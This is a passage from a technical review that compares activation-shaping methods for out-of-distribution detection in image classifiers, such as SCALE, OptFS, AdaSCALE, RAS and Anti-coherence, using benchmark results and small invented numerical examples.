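If ImageNet is the exception, the theorem predicts a gain, a loss and a gain in each of the first three rows, and a loss, a gain and a loss in the last. Seven of these twelve predictions are correct, which is hardly better than guessing.

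The condition does better at ranking ASH-S against SCALE, and is right in three set-ups. But the two methods differ by only about 0.2 points in two of those set-ups, and the prediction is wrong on CIFAR-10, where the difference is largest. SCALE beats ASH-S in two set-ups and the condition holds in only one, so at least one ranking would be wrong no matter which set-up met the condition.

Ranking ASH-S against SCALE is also a different task from predicting whether either will beat the energy score. By the condition, scaling should hurt detection on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, yet both methods improve on the energy score there. This may be because the condition compares dataset averages, while detection depends on how r combines with each image's logit. SCALE ranks images roughly by r + log ℓ, where ℓ is the largest unscaled logit. Four invented images show how r can help even when it is higher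 on average for OOD images.

| Image | log ℓ | r | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, strong peak | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| ID, flat | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| OOD, moderate peak | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| OOD, flat | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

The average r is higher for the OOD images (2.5) than for the ID images (2.0), which is the wrong order for detection. The logit alone ranks the flat ID image below one of the OOD images. Adding r to the logit ranks all four pairs correctly, because r is high where the logit is low. This relation is plausible in real networks, since a strong peak tends to raise the largest logit and lower r. The profiles and the condition both omit this relation, so they may explain SCALE's loss on CIFAR-10 but not its gain on ImageNet-200.

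### How the percentile can hide or create a gain

As on ViT-B/16, a method can appear to fail because the hyperparameter search omits a setting that nearly turns it off. For ReAct this setting is a very high cap, and for SCALE it is the 0th percentile, which ranks inputs almost the same way as their largest logit.

On CIFAR-10, the search by Kim and colleagues selected the mildest available setting for all three methods they tested from this group, the 99th percentile for ReAct and the 65th for ASH-S and SCALE. Scoring by the largest logit gives an AUROC of 89.55% on that network, so allowing the 0th percentile could have reduced SCALE's loss from 3.4 points to about 0.1, but only because SCALE would then have had almost no effect. A high enough cap would likewise have avoided ReAct's loss on RegNet-Y-16.

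The percentile can also determine whether a method improves detection at all, as it did for ASH-B on the DenseNet-121 in the original ASH paper. A poorly chosen percentile may therefore partly explain the poor near-OOD result for ASH on DenseNet-201.

Users can choose the better setting by tuning on OOD images, but in practice they may not have any. Kim and colleagues also drew their validation images for ImageNet from OpenImage-O, the source of one of the five test sets, so their search favours settings that suit this collection. Because OpenImage-O is a far-OOD set, the search also can't reveal whether a setting that helps with far-OOD images hurts with near-OOD ones, as ASH does on DenseNet-201.

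AdaSCALE, which chooses a percentile for each image from a tuned range, shows how much the search can affect a ranking. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, Guglielmo and Masana report 91.62% for AdaSCALE's activation-scaling version and 90.42% for SCALE. Kim and colleagues report 88.85% and 90.24% on the same five test sets. The SCALE results nearly agree, but AdaSCALE is 1.2 points above SCALE in the first comparison and 1.4 points below it in the second.

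A likely reason is that Kim and colleagues fixed the lower end of AdaSCALE's range at the 60th percentile and tuned only the upper end. Regmi tuned both ends for his main results and calls the drop in performance from fixing the lower end trivial. Average AUROC over eight networks drops from 80.50% to 79.72% on near-OOD images and from 92.73% to 91.82% on far-OOD images. These drops are small compared with AdaSCALE's average gain over SCALE, but not compared with the gaps between the best methods on a ResNet-50. The two groups' implementations may also differ in other ways.

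### The same architecture with different weights

PyTorch's image library offers two sets of ImageNet weights for the ResNet-50, with accuracies of about 76% and 81%. Guglielmo and Masana report an accuracy of 76.17%, so their main comparison used the older set. Kim and colleagues almost certainly used the same weights, since their energy-score AUROCs are within 0.3 points of Guglielmo and Masana's on four of the five test sets. For RegNet-Y-16, which Regmi also took from PyTorch, the library offers weights trained only on ImageNet and weights trained first on a very large collection of Instagram photographs. The extra photographs might improve the energy score and leave less room for activation shaping to help, so the RegNet losses can't be attributed to the architecture alone.

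Regmi also ran SCALE, with its settings unchanged, on a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Near-OOD AUROC was 76.10%, compared with 74.20% for the ordinary network, and far-OOD AUROC was 94.40%, compared with 95.39%. SCALE therefore performs about as well on both networks, but without the energy score's results for the adversarially trained one, it isn't clear whether SCALE keeps its gain over the energy score.

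The effect is larger for detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance, for which Guglielmo and Masana report results with both sets of ResNet-50 weights. With the older weights, average FPR95 is 71.93% for the standard distance and 50.56% for the relative distance. With the newer weights, the standard distance does better, at 49.5% compared with 62.5%. These detectors don't shape activations, and some details of the two tests may differ, but changing the weights seems able to reverse a ranking even when the architecture, including its BatchNorm and ReLU, stays the same.

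## Can activation shaping be made to work on every architecture?

Several newer methods aim to work on any network, whether or not its activations can be negative. On networks with negative activations, the best of them beats the maximum softmax probability (MSP) by about three AUROC points, compared with nine on networks with a rectified output. The new methods therefore avoid the collapse in performance seen with ASH and SCALE, but they provide only about a third of the benefit that activation shaping brings to a ResNet.

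### Learning the shape from training data

ReAct's cap is a rule that its authors designed by hand. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, instead estimate from training data how much each range of activation values should count. Their method, OptFS, works in four steps:

1. It splits the range between the 0.1th and 99.9th percentiles of the training activations into K intervals of equal width. Zhao and colleagues use K = 100.
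2. For each training image, it adds up the products wᵢhᵢ of the units whose activation falls in interval k, where wᵢ is the weight from unit i to the predicted class. The average over all images is Iₖ.
3. It gives each interval the weight θₖ = √K · Iₖ / ‖I‖, where ‖I‖ is the length of the vector of all K averages.
4. For a test image, it multiplies each activation by the weight of its interval and recomputes the predicted class's logit, which is the score.

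The score is high when an image's evidence comes from the same ranges of values as it does for training images. In the following invented example with three intervals, both images have a logit of 8 before shaping.

| | Strongly negative | Near zero | Strongly positive | Logit | OptFS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution in training | 3 | 0.5 | 4 | – | – |
| Weight θ | 1.03 | 0.17 | 1.38 | – | – |
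| ID image | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 8 | 9.39 |
| OOD image | 1 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7.07 |

OptFS can handle negative activations. If strongly negative activations usually support the predicted class, OptFS gives their interval a large positive weight, whereas ASH would delete them. On a ResNet, OptFS behaves more like ReAct, because few training activations are very high and so the top intervals have small totals.

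Zhao and colleagues would ideally choose the weights that maximize the average gap between ID and OOD logits, but this requires OOD data. They drop the OOD term because OOD images that resemble the training data should have a similar pattern of contributions, and very different images should have small contributions. On the ResNet-50, the resulting weights are close to those they obtained with iNaturalist as OOD data. Like ReAct's derivation, the argument covers only averages, not the spread of the scores.

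The number of intervals, K, seems to matter less than one might expect. By tuning K, Kim and colleagues chose 100 for five networks but only 3 for Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, barely enough to separate the two tails from the middle.

No single shape is likely to be best for all OOD data. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) derives different optimal shapes for Gaussian, Laplace and inverse Gaussian OOD activations. It proposes a piecewise linear function that can approximate all of them but has seven parameters to tune.

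LAPS, which extends the idea of BATS to networks without BatchNorm, gives each unit its own upper and lower limit. As *TSRE* (2025) and Kim and colleagues describe it, LAPS moves each activation into the range

μᵢ − λᵢ⁽²⁾σᵢ ≤ hᵢ ≤ μᵢ + λᵢ⁽¹⁾σᵢ

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the unit's mean and standard deviation on training data. Kim and colleagues give the two widths as

λᵢ⁽¹⁾ = λ + m(μ̄ − μᵢ) + n(σ̄ − σᵢ)  λᵢ⁽²⁾ = λ − m(μ̄ − μᵢ) + n(σ̄ − σᵢ)

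Here μ̄ and σ̄ are averages over all units, and λ, m and n are settings to tune. A unit whose activations vary little gets a wider range relative to its own standard deviation. A unit with a low average gets more room above and less below.

The lower limit restrains large negative activations with negative weights, which ReAct does not. On the two ResNets, where activations can't be negative, LAPS's AUROC is 0.6 and 0.3 points lower than ReAct's. But it is 3.0 points higher on MobileNetV2, which also has no negative activations, so the separate limits for each unit must help on some networks too.

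### Changing SCALE's multiplier

LTS, AdaSCALE and Anti-coherence all keep SCALE's central idea of multiplying an image's evidence by a factor that depends on the ratio r.

*Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, 2024) introduced LTS, which multiplies the finished logits by r². Kim and colleagues describe r as computed after a ReLU, but the logits are still computed from the unrectified activations, so negative activations still contribute to them. LTS never changes the predicted class because it scales the biases along with the rest of each logit.

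LTS squares r, while SCALE takes its exponential. LTS therefore ranks images roughly by 2 log r + log ℓ, where ℓ is the largest logit, and SCALE by r + log ℓ. As a result, LTS responds more strongly than SCALE to a change in r when r is below 2, and less strongly when r is above 2. A stronger response is a disadvantage if OOD images have the higher r, as they probably do on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, where Kim and colleagues measured an AUROC about seven points lower for LTS than for SCALE.

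AdaSCALE addresses the choice of percentile. Regmi found that the strongest activations of OOD images move more when the image changes slightly, and AdaSCALE uses this movement to set a percentile for each image:

1. It computes how strongly each pixel value affects the predicted class's logit and selects the 5% with the least effect.
2. It shifts these values by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient and runs the network again.
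3. It adds up how far the top 1% of activations moved, multiplies the total by 10, and adds the sum of the positive values among the top 5% after the change.
4. It computes F, the share of ID validation images whose result is no higher than this image's.
5. It sets the percentile to p = p_min + (1 − F)(p_max − p_min) and computes r.

An image with unstable activations gets a low percentile, and therefore a small r and a small multiplier. AdaSCALE-A then multiplies the activations by exp(r), as SCALE does, and AdaSCALE-L multiplies the logits by r², as LTS does.

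Used alone as a score, the movement of the top activations has a near-OOD AUROC of 72.32% on the ResNet-50, below SCALE's 74.20%. Using it to set SCALE's percentile raises AUROC to 78.14%, so it seems to add information that r and the logits lack. Choosing pixels at random works about as well as choosing those with the least effect.

Regmi's formula for r sums signed activations, so cancellation should still be a problem. But Kim and colleagues measured 78.62% for AdaSCALE-A on ViT-B/16, ten points above SCALE and almost the same as SCALE with a ReLU in the ratio, so the code may rectify the activations first, as LTS does.

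Kim and colleagues' own method, Anti-coherence, computes SCALE's ratio from absolute values and then subtracts a penalty for conflicting evidence:

r_anti = r_abs − λA, with A = N / (P + N)

P is the sum of the terms wᵢhᵢ that raise the predicted class's logit, and N is the sum of the absolute values of the terms that lower it. Without the bias, the logit is P − N. The table shows two invented images with the same logit and the same r_abs.

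| Image | P | N | Logit | A | Penalty at λ = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.25 | 3 |
| OOD | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.375 | 4.5 |

The contributions to the OOD image's logit are larger than those to the ID image's, but they mostly cancel. Its extra penalty of 1.5 makes its multiplier about 4.5 times smaller than the ID image's.

Since A = ½ − ½ · (P − N)/(P + N), subtracting the penalty λA is the same, apart from a constant, as adding λ/2 times the ratio of the logit to the total size of its terms. This ratio doesn't change if all activations double, so it measures how well the pattern of activations fits the predicted class.

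Compared with SCALE using absolute values, the penalty raises AUROC by 1.3 to 5.8 points on the seven networks with negative activations and by 0.3 to 0.6 points on the three without. One result, FPR95 on ViT-B/16, gets worse, rising from 61.10% to 63.18%.

### RAS and the order of the activations

Guglielmo and Masana's method, RAS, sorts the activations of each ID image and averages the sorted vectors into one reference profile. It then replaces each of a test image's activations with the profile value of the same rank, so the unit with the highest activation gets the profile's highest value. This replacement uses neither a ratio nor a percentile.

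Suppose a network has four units and the ID data consist of two images, with activations (2, 4, −1, 1) and (1, 0, −1, 2). Sorted from high to low, they are (4, 2, 1, −1) and (2, 1, 0, −1), and the profile is their average, (3, 1.5, 0.5, −1). The table shows the profile applied to the first ID image and to an OOD image. The predicted class has weights of 1, 1, −1 and 0.

| Image | Activations | Logit | Activations after RAS | Logit after RAS |
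|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 2, 4, −1, 1 | 7 | 1.5, 3, −1, 0.5 | 5.5 |
| OOD | 0.5, 6, −3, 1 | 9.5 | 0.5, 3, −1, 1.5 | 4.5 |

In the OOD image, the second unit is the most active and receives 3, the fourth receives 1.5, the first 0.5 and the third −1. The OOD image had the higher logit because of its extreme values at the second and third units, and RAS removes that advantage.

After this step, every image has the same set of values, and images differ only in which unit has which value. The score then depends on whether the most active units are those that favour one class and the least active are those that oppose it. This ordering of units is evidently useful, as the ASH-RAND experiment also suggested.

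RAS also removes everything that r measures, which worsens detection where r works well. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, RAS has an AUROC of 86.55%, compared with 90.42% for SCALE and 87.15% for ReAct. Guglielmo and Masana write that RAS beats every compared method in all but one of eight set-ups, which is true by FPR95, but by AUROC it leads in only five. ASH-S and SCALE have higher AUROCs on ImageNet-200, as does ReAct on EfficientNet-B0.

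### Why raising and lowering activations both help

RAS raises some activations and lowers others, combining two changes that Guglielmo and Masana tested separately in the experiments described earlier. The table shows the change in AUROC relative to the energy score, averaged over each set-up's OOD datasets. The last column shows the gap between the average ID and OOD scores, in standard deviations, before and after applying the full method.

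| Set-up | Raising only | Lowering only | Both | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.13 | +1.53 | +0.20 | 1.95, 1.87 |
| CIFAR-100 | +0.88 | +1.16 | +1.53 | 1.19, 1.33 |
| ImageNet-200 | +1.86 | +1.01 | +2.45 | 1.52, 2.02 |
| ImageNet | +2.17 | +2.01 | +2.86 | 1.36, 1.71 |

Each change improves detection on average in every set-up, so suppressing high activations, as ReAct does, is only one way to improve it. Making both changes works best in three set-ups, but on CIFAR-10 lowering alone is better, and the full method loses 1.95 points on MNIST (handwritten digits) and 2.97 on SVHN.

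The gains come from a smaller spread of energy scores within each group. On ImageNet, the standard deviation falls from 4.38 to 3.12 for ID images and from 2.48 to 1.87 for OOD images. The two groups of scores therefore overlap less, even though the ID average falls from 17.16 to 16.94 and the OOD average rises from 12.31 to 12.55. The spread shrinks because, under RAS, images can no longer differ in the size or shape of their activation vectors.

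### Results on ten networks

Kim and colleagues ran all of these methods except RAS on ten ImageNet networks. The table gives averages over OpenOOD's five test sets and reports AUROC separately for the three networks with rectified outputs (ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and MobileNetV2) and the other seven.

| Method | AUROC, all ten | FPR95, all ten | AUROC, rectified | AUROC, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
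| MSP | 81.0 | 65.5 | 80.5 | 81.2 |
| Energy | 73.9 | 72.1 | 83.1 | 70.0 |
| ReAct | 82.1 | 65.7 | 86.0 | 80.4 |
| SCALE | 71.3 | 70.4 | 89.1 | 63.7 |
| SCALE with absolute values | 83.1 | 56.2 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| LTS | 80.8 | 58.5 | 89.0 | 77.2 |
| AdaSCALE-A | 83.0 | 59.6 | 87.5 | 81.1 |
| LAPS | 84.3 | 61.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| OptFS | 84.7 | 58.1 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| Anti-coherence | 85.8 | 52.8 | 89.5 | 84.2 |

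LAPS and OptFS, which use training data to reshape activation values, do well on the seven networks with negative activations but trail SCALE by more than two points on the rectified networks. LTS does about as well as SCALE on the rectified networks but is four points worse than the MSP on the other seven. Anti-coherence does well on both groups, probably because it combines the repaired ratio with its measure of conflicting evidence.

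Anti-coherence leads OptFS by only 0.3 AUROC points across the seven networks, and Kim and colleagues tuned it more, trying 80 combinations of settings for it and seven for OptFS. However, the search for Anti-coherence picked the largest available λ on four networks, so a wider search might have improved it further. Its advantage in FPR95 is clearer, as it has the lowest value on every network except ViT-B/16, where SCALE with absolute values does better.

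Near-OOD images remain difficult. On both Swins, the MSP has a higher AUROC on SSB-Hard than any of these methods, at 71.30% and 73.30%, while Anti-coherence reaches 67.72% and 70.13%. The newer methods outperform the MSP on far-OOD images. On OpenImage-O, for example, Anti-coherence beats it by 9.0 points on Swin-B.

This comparison omits RAS, but Guglielmo and Masana tested it on the same test sets, and their baseline results on two networks closely match those of Kim and colleagues. Without any tuning, RAS comes close to the best methods on both networks. On ViT-B/16, RAS reaches 81.48%, compared with 82.25% for OptFS and 82.92% for Anti-coherence. On ConvNeXt-B, RAS reaches 84.86%, compared with 85.50% for OptFS and 86.32% for Anti-coherence.

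The ranking changes on smaller images. Kim and colleagues tested one ResNet-18 for each CIFAR dataset, and the table gives average AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 89.64 | 79.48 |
| SCALE | 86.21 | 80.64 |
| LTS | 78.82 | 81.26 |
| AdaSCALE-A | 87.71 | 80.79 |
| LAPS | 89.99 | 79.40 |
| OptFS | 88.75 | 79.20 |
| Anti-coherence | 91.62 | 79.38 |

Anti-coherence is the best method on CIFAR-10 but falls slightly below the plain energy score on CIFAR-100. Kim and colleagues suspect that CIFAR-100 has too few training images per class to produce informative activations, but a shortage of images doesn't explain why SCALE, LTS and AdaSCALE improve on the energy score there.

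### AdaSCALE against OptFS

Regmi reports the opposite ranking of AdaSCALE and OptFS. Over his eight ImageNet networks, AdaSCALE-A has a higher AUROC than OptFS on both near-OOD images (80.50% to 73.88%) and far-OOD images (92.73% to 89.67%). His headline gains of 14.94% and 21.67% in FPR95 are relative reductions, equal to 10.7 and 8.3 percentage points. The two comparisons share four networks, and the table gives AdaSCALE-A's AUROC minus that of OptFS.

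| Network | Regmi, near-OOD | Regmi, far-OOD | Kim and colleagues, all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | +8.01 | +2.27 | +1.21 |
| ResNet-101 | +5.85 | +2.40 | +1.05 |
| ViT-B/16 | +0.41 | −0.52 | −3.63 |
| Swin-B | +0.42 | −0.65 | −4.06 |

Regmi and Kim and colleagues both find that AdaSCALE outperforms OptFS on the ResNets. On the two transformers, Regmi finds a tie, while Kim and colleagues find OptFS ahead. Much of the conflict in the averages therefore comes from the choice of networks. Six of Regmi's eight networks use BatchNorm, and AdaSCALE's largest near-OOD leads over OptFS are on RegNet-Y-16 (14.0 points) and EfficientNetV2-L (11.7 points). Seven of Kim and colleagues' ten networks have negative activations.

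The test sets also matter because Regmi's near-OOD average includes ImageNet-O, whose images were chosen to be hard for a ResNet-50. If AdaSCALE's lead on SSB-Hard and NINCO were as large as Kim and colleagues measured, its lead on ImageNet-O would have to be about 15 points to produce the 8.01 in the table. Better tuning on SSB-Hard and NINCO would lower this estimate.

The remaining disagreement seems to concern AdaSCALE rather than OptFS. On Swin-B, the two groups' far-OOD AUROCs for OptFS differ by less than a point (87.79% and 88.71%). For AdaSCALE-A, Regmi reports 87.14%, while Kim and colleagues' three far-OOD results average 82.24%. Kim and colleagues' narrower percentile search lowers AUROC by less than one point on average, so a difference in the code may also contribute to the gap.

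### Independent checks of the other methods

OptFS has performed well in tests by other groups. Regmi calls it the best earlier method for generalizing across architectures, and it has the highest average AUROC of the earlier methods that Kim and colleagues tested.

The evidence for LTS is weaker. Djurisic and colleagues claim that LTS matches OptFS in AUROC and has a much lower FPR95 across different architectures. In the ten-network comparison, LTS has almost the same FPR95 as OptFS but an AUROC four points lower. In Regmi's comparison, LTS matches OptFS in AUROC on near-OOD images but is five points lower on far-OOD images, and its FPR95 is higher on both. Djurisic and colleagues used the original four ImageNet test sets, which contain no near-OOD images, but this can't explain why LTS does worse than OptFS on far-OOD images in Regmi's comparison.

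The LTS result on Swin-B needs checking. Regmi reports a far-OOD AUROC of 44.80%, whereas Kim and colleagues' results average 80.83%. The two groups' results for the energy score on this network differ by only two points, so the test images are unlikely to explain the gap. In Regmi's comparison, LTS is 5.2 points behind OptFS on far-OOD images when Swin-B is included, but about 0.2 points ahead when it is excluded.

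For RAS and Anti-coherence, the results above come only from the groups that proposed them.

### What the methods need

| Method | Problem it addresses | Data or computation beyond one pass | Settings to tune |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptFS | A hand-designed shape that fits only some networks | Training activations | Number of intervals |
| LAPS | Unusual values in either direction | Mean and standard deviation of each unit in training | λ, m and n |
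| LTS | Cancellation in r | None | Percentile |
| AdaSCALE | One percentile for all images | Some ID images, a gradient and a second pass | Percentile range |
| RAS | Dependence on r and on a percentile | Some ID images | None |
| Anti-coherence | Cancellation in r, conflicting evidence | None | Percentile and λ |

The need for ID images is a small obstacle for RAS and AdaSCALE. Guglielmo and Masana found that a few images are enough for RAS to beat the energy score, and that held-out images work as well as training images. AdaSCALE's near-OOD AUROC on the ResNet-50 is 78.52% with ten ID images and 78.98% with 5,000.

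AdaSCALE's main drawback is that it is slow. Regmi measured its latency at 2.91 times that of SCALE, or 1.56 times if AdaSCALE changes random pixels, which requires no gradient. OptFS takes about as long as SCALE.

Anti-coherence and LTS need no training data, but Kim and colleagues still used OOD validation images to choose the methods' settings. A user without such images would have to guess the percentile and, for Anti-coherence, λ as well. On EfficientNet-B1 and MobileNetV2, Anti-coherence's AUROC falls again if λ is too large, most clearly on Textures. RAS has no settings to tune.

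### The gap to distance-based detectors

In tests by Kim and colleagues on the seven networks with negative activations, even the best activation-shaping method, Anti-coherence, always trailed at least one detector that compares an image's features with stored training features or class averages. The gap in AUROC ranged from 1.7 to 4.0 points. The Mahalanobis distance averages 86.8% on these networks, compared with 84.2% for Anti-coherence, but only 63.5% on the three rectified networks, where Anti-coherence reaches 89.5%. CADRef is more consistent, with 86.5% on the seven networks and 88.6% on the rectified ones. Much like Anti-coherence, it separates the terms that raise the predicted logit from those that lower it, but it then compares each group with class averages from training. Distance-based detectors can also fail on transformers. Yang and colleagues measured 44.8% on a ViT-B/16 for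 a detector that uses the distance to the nearest training features, while Kim and colleagues measured 84.01% for the same type of detector on a ViT-B/16 with different weights.
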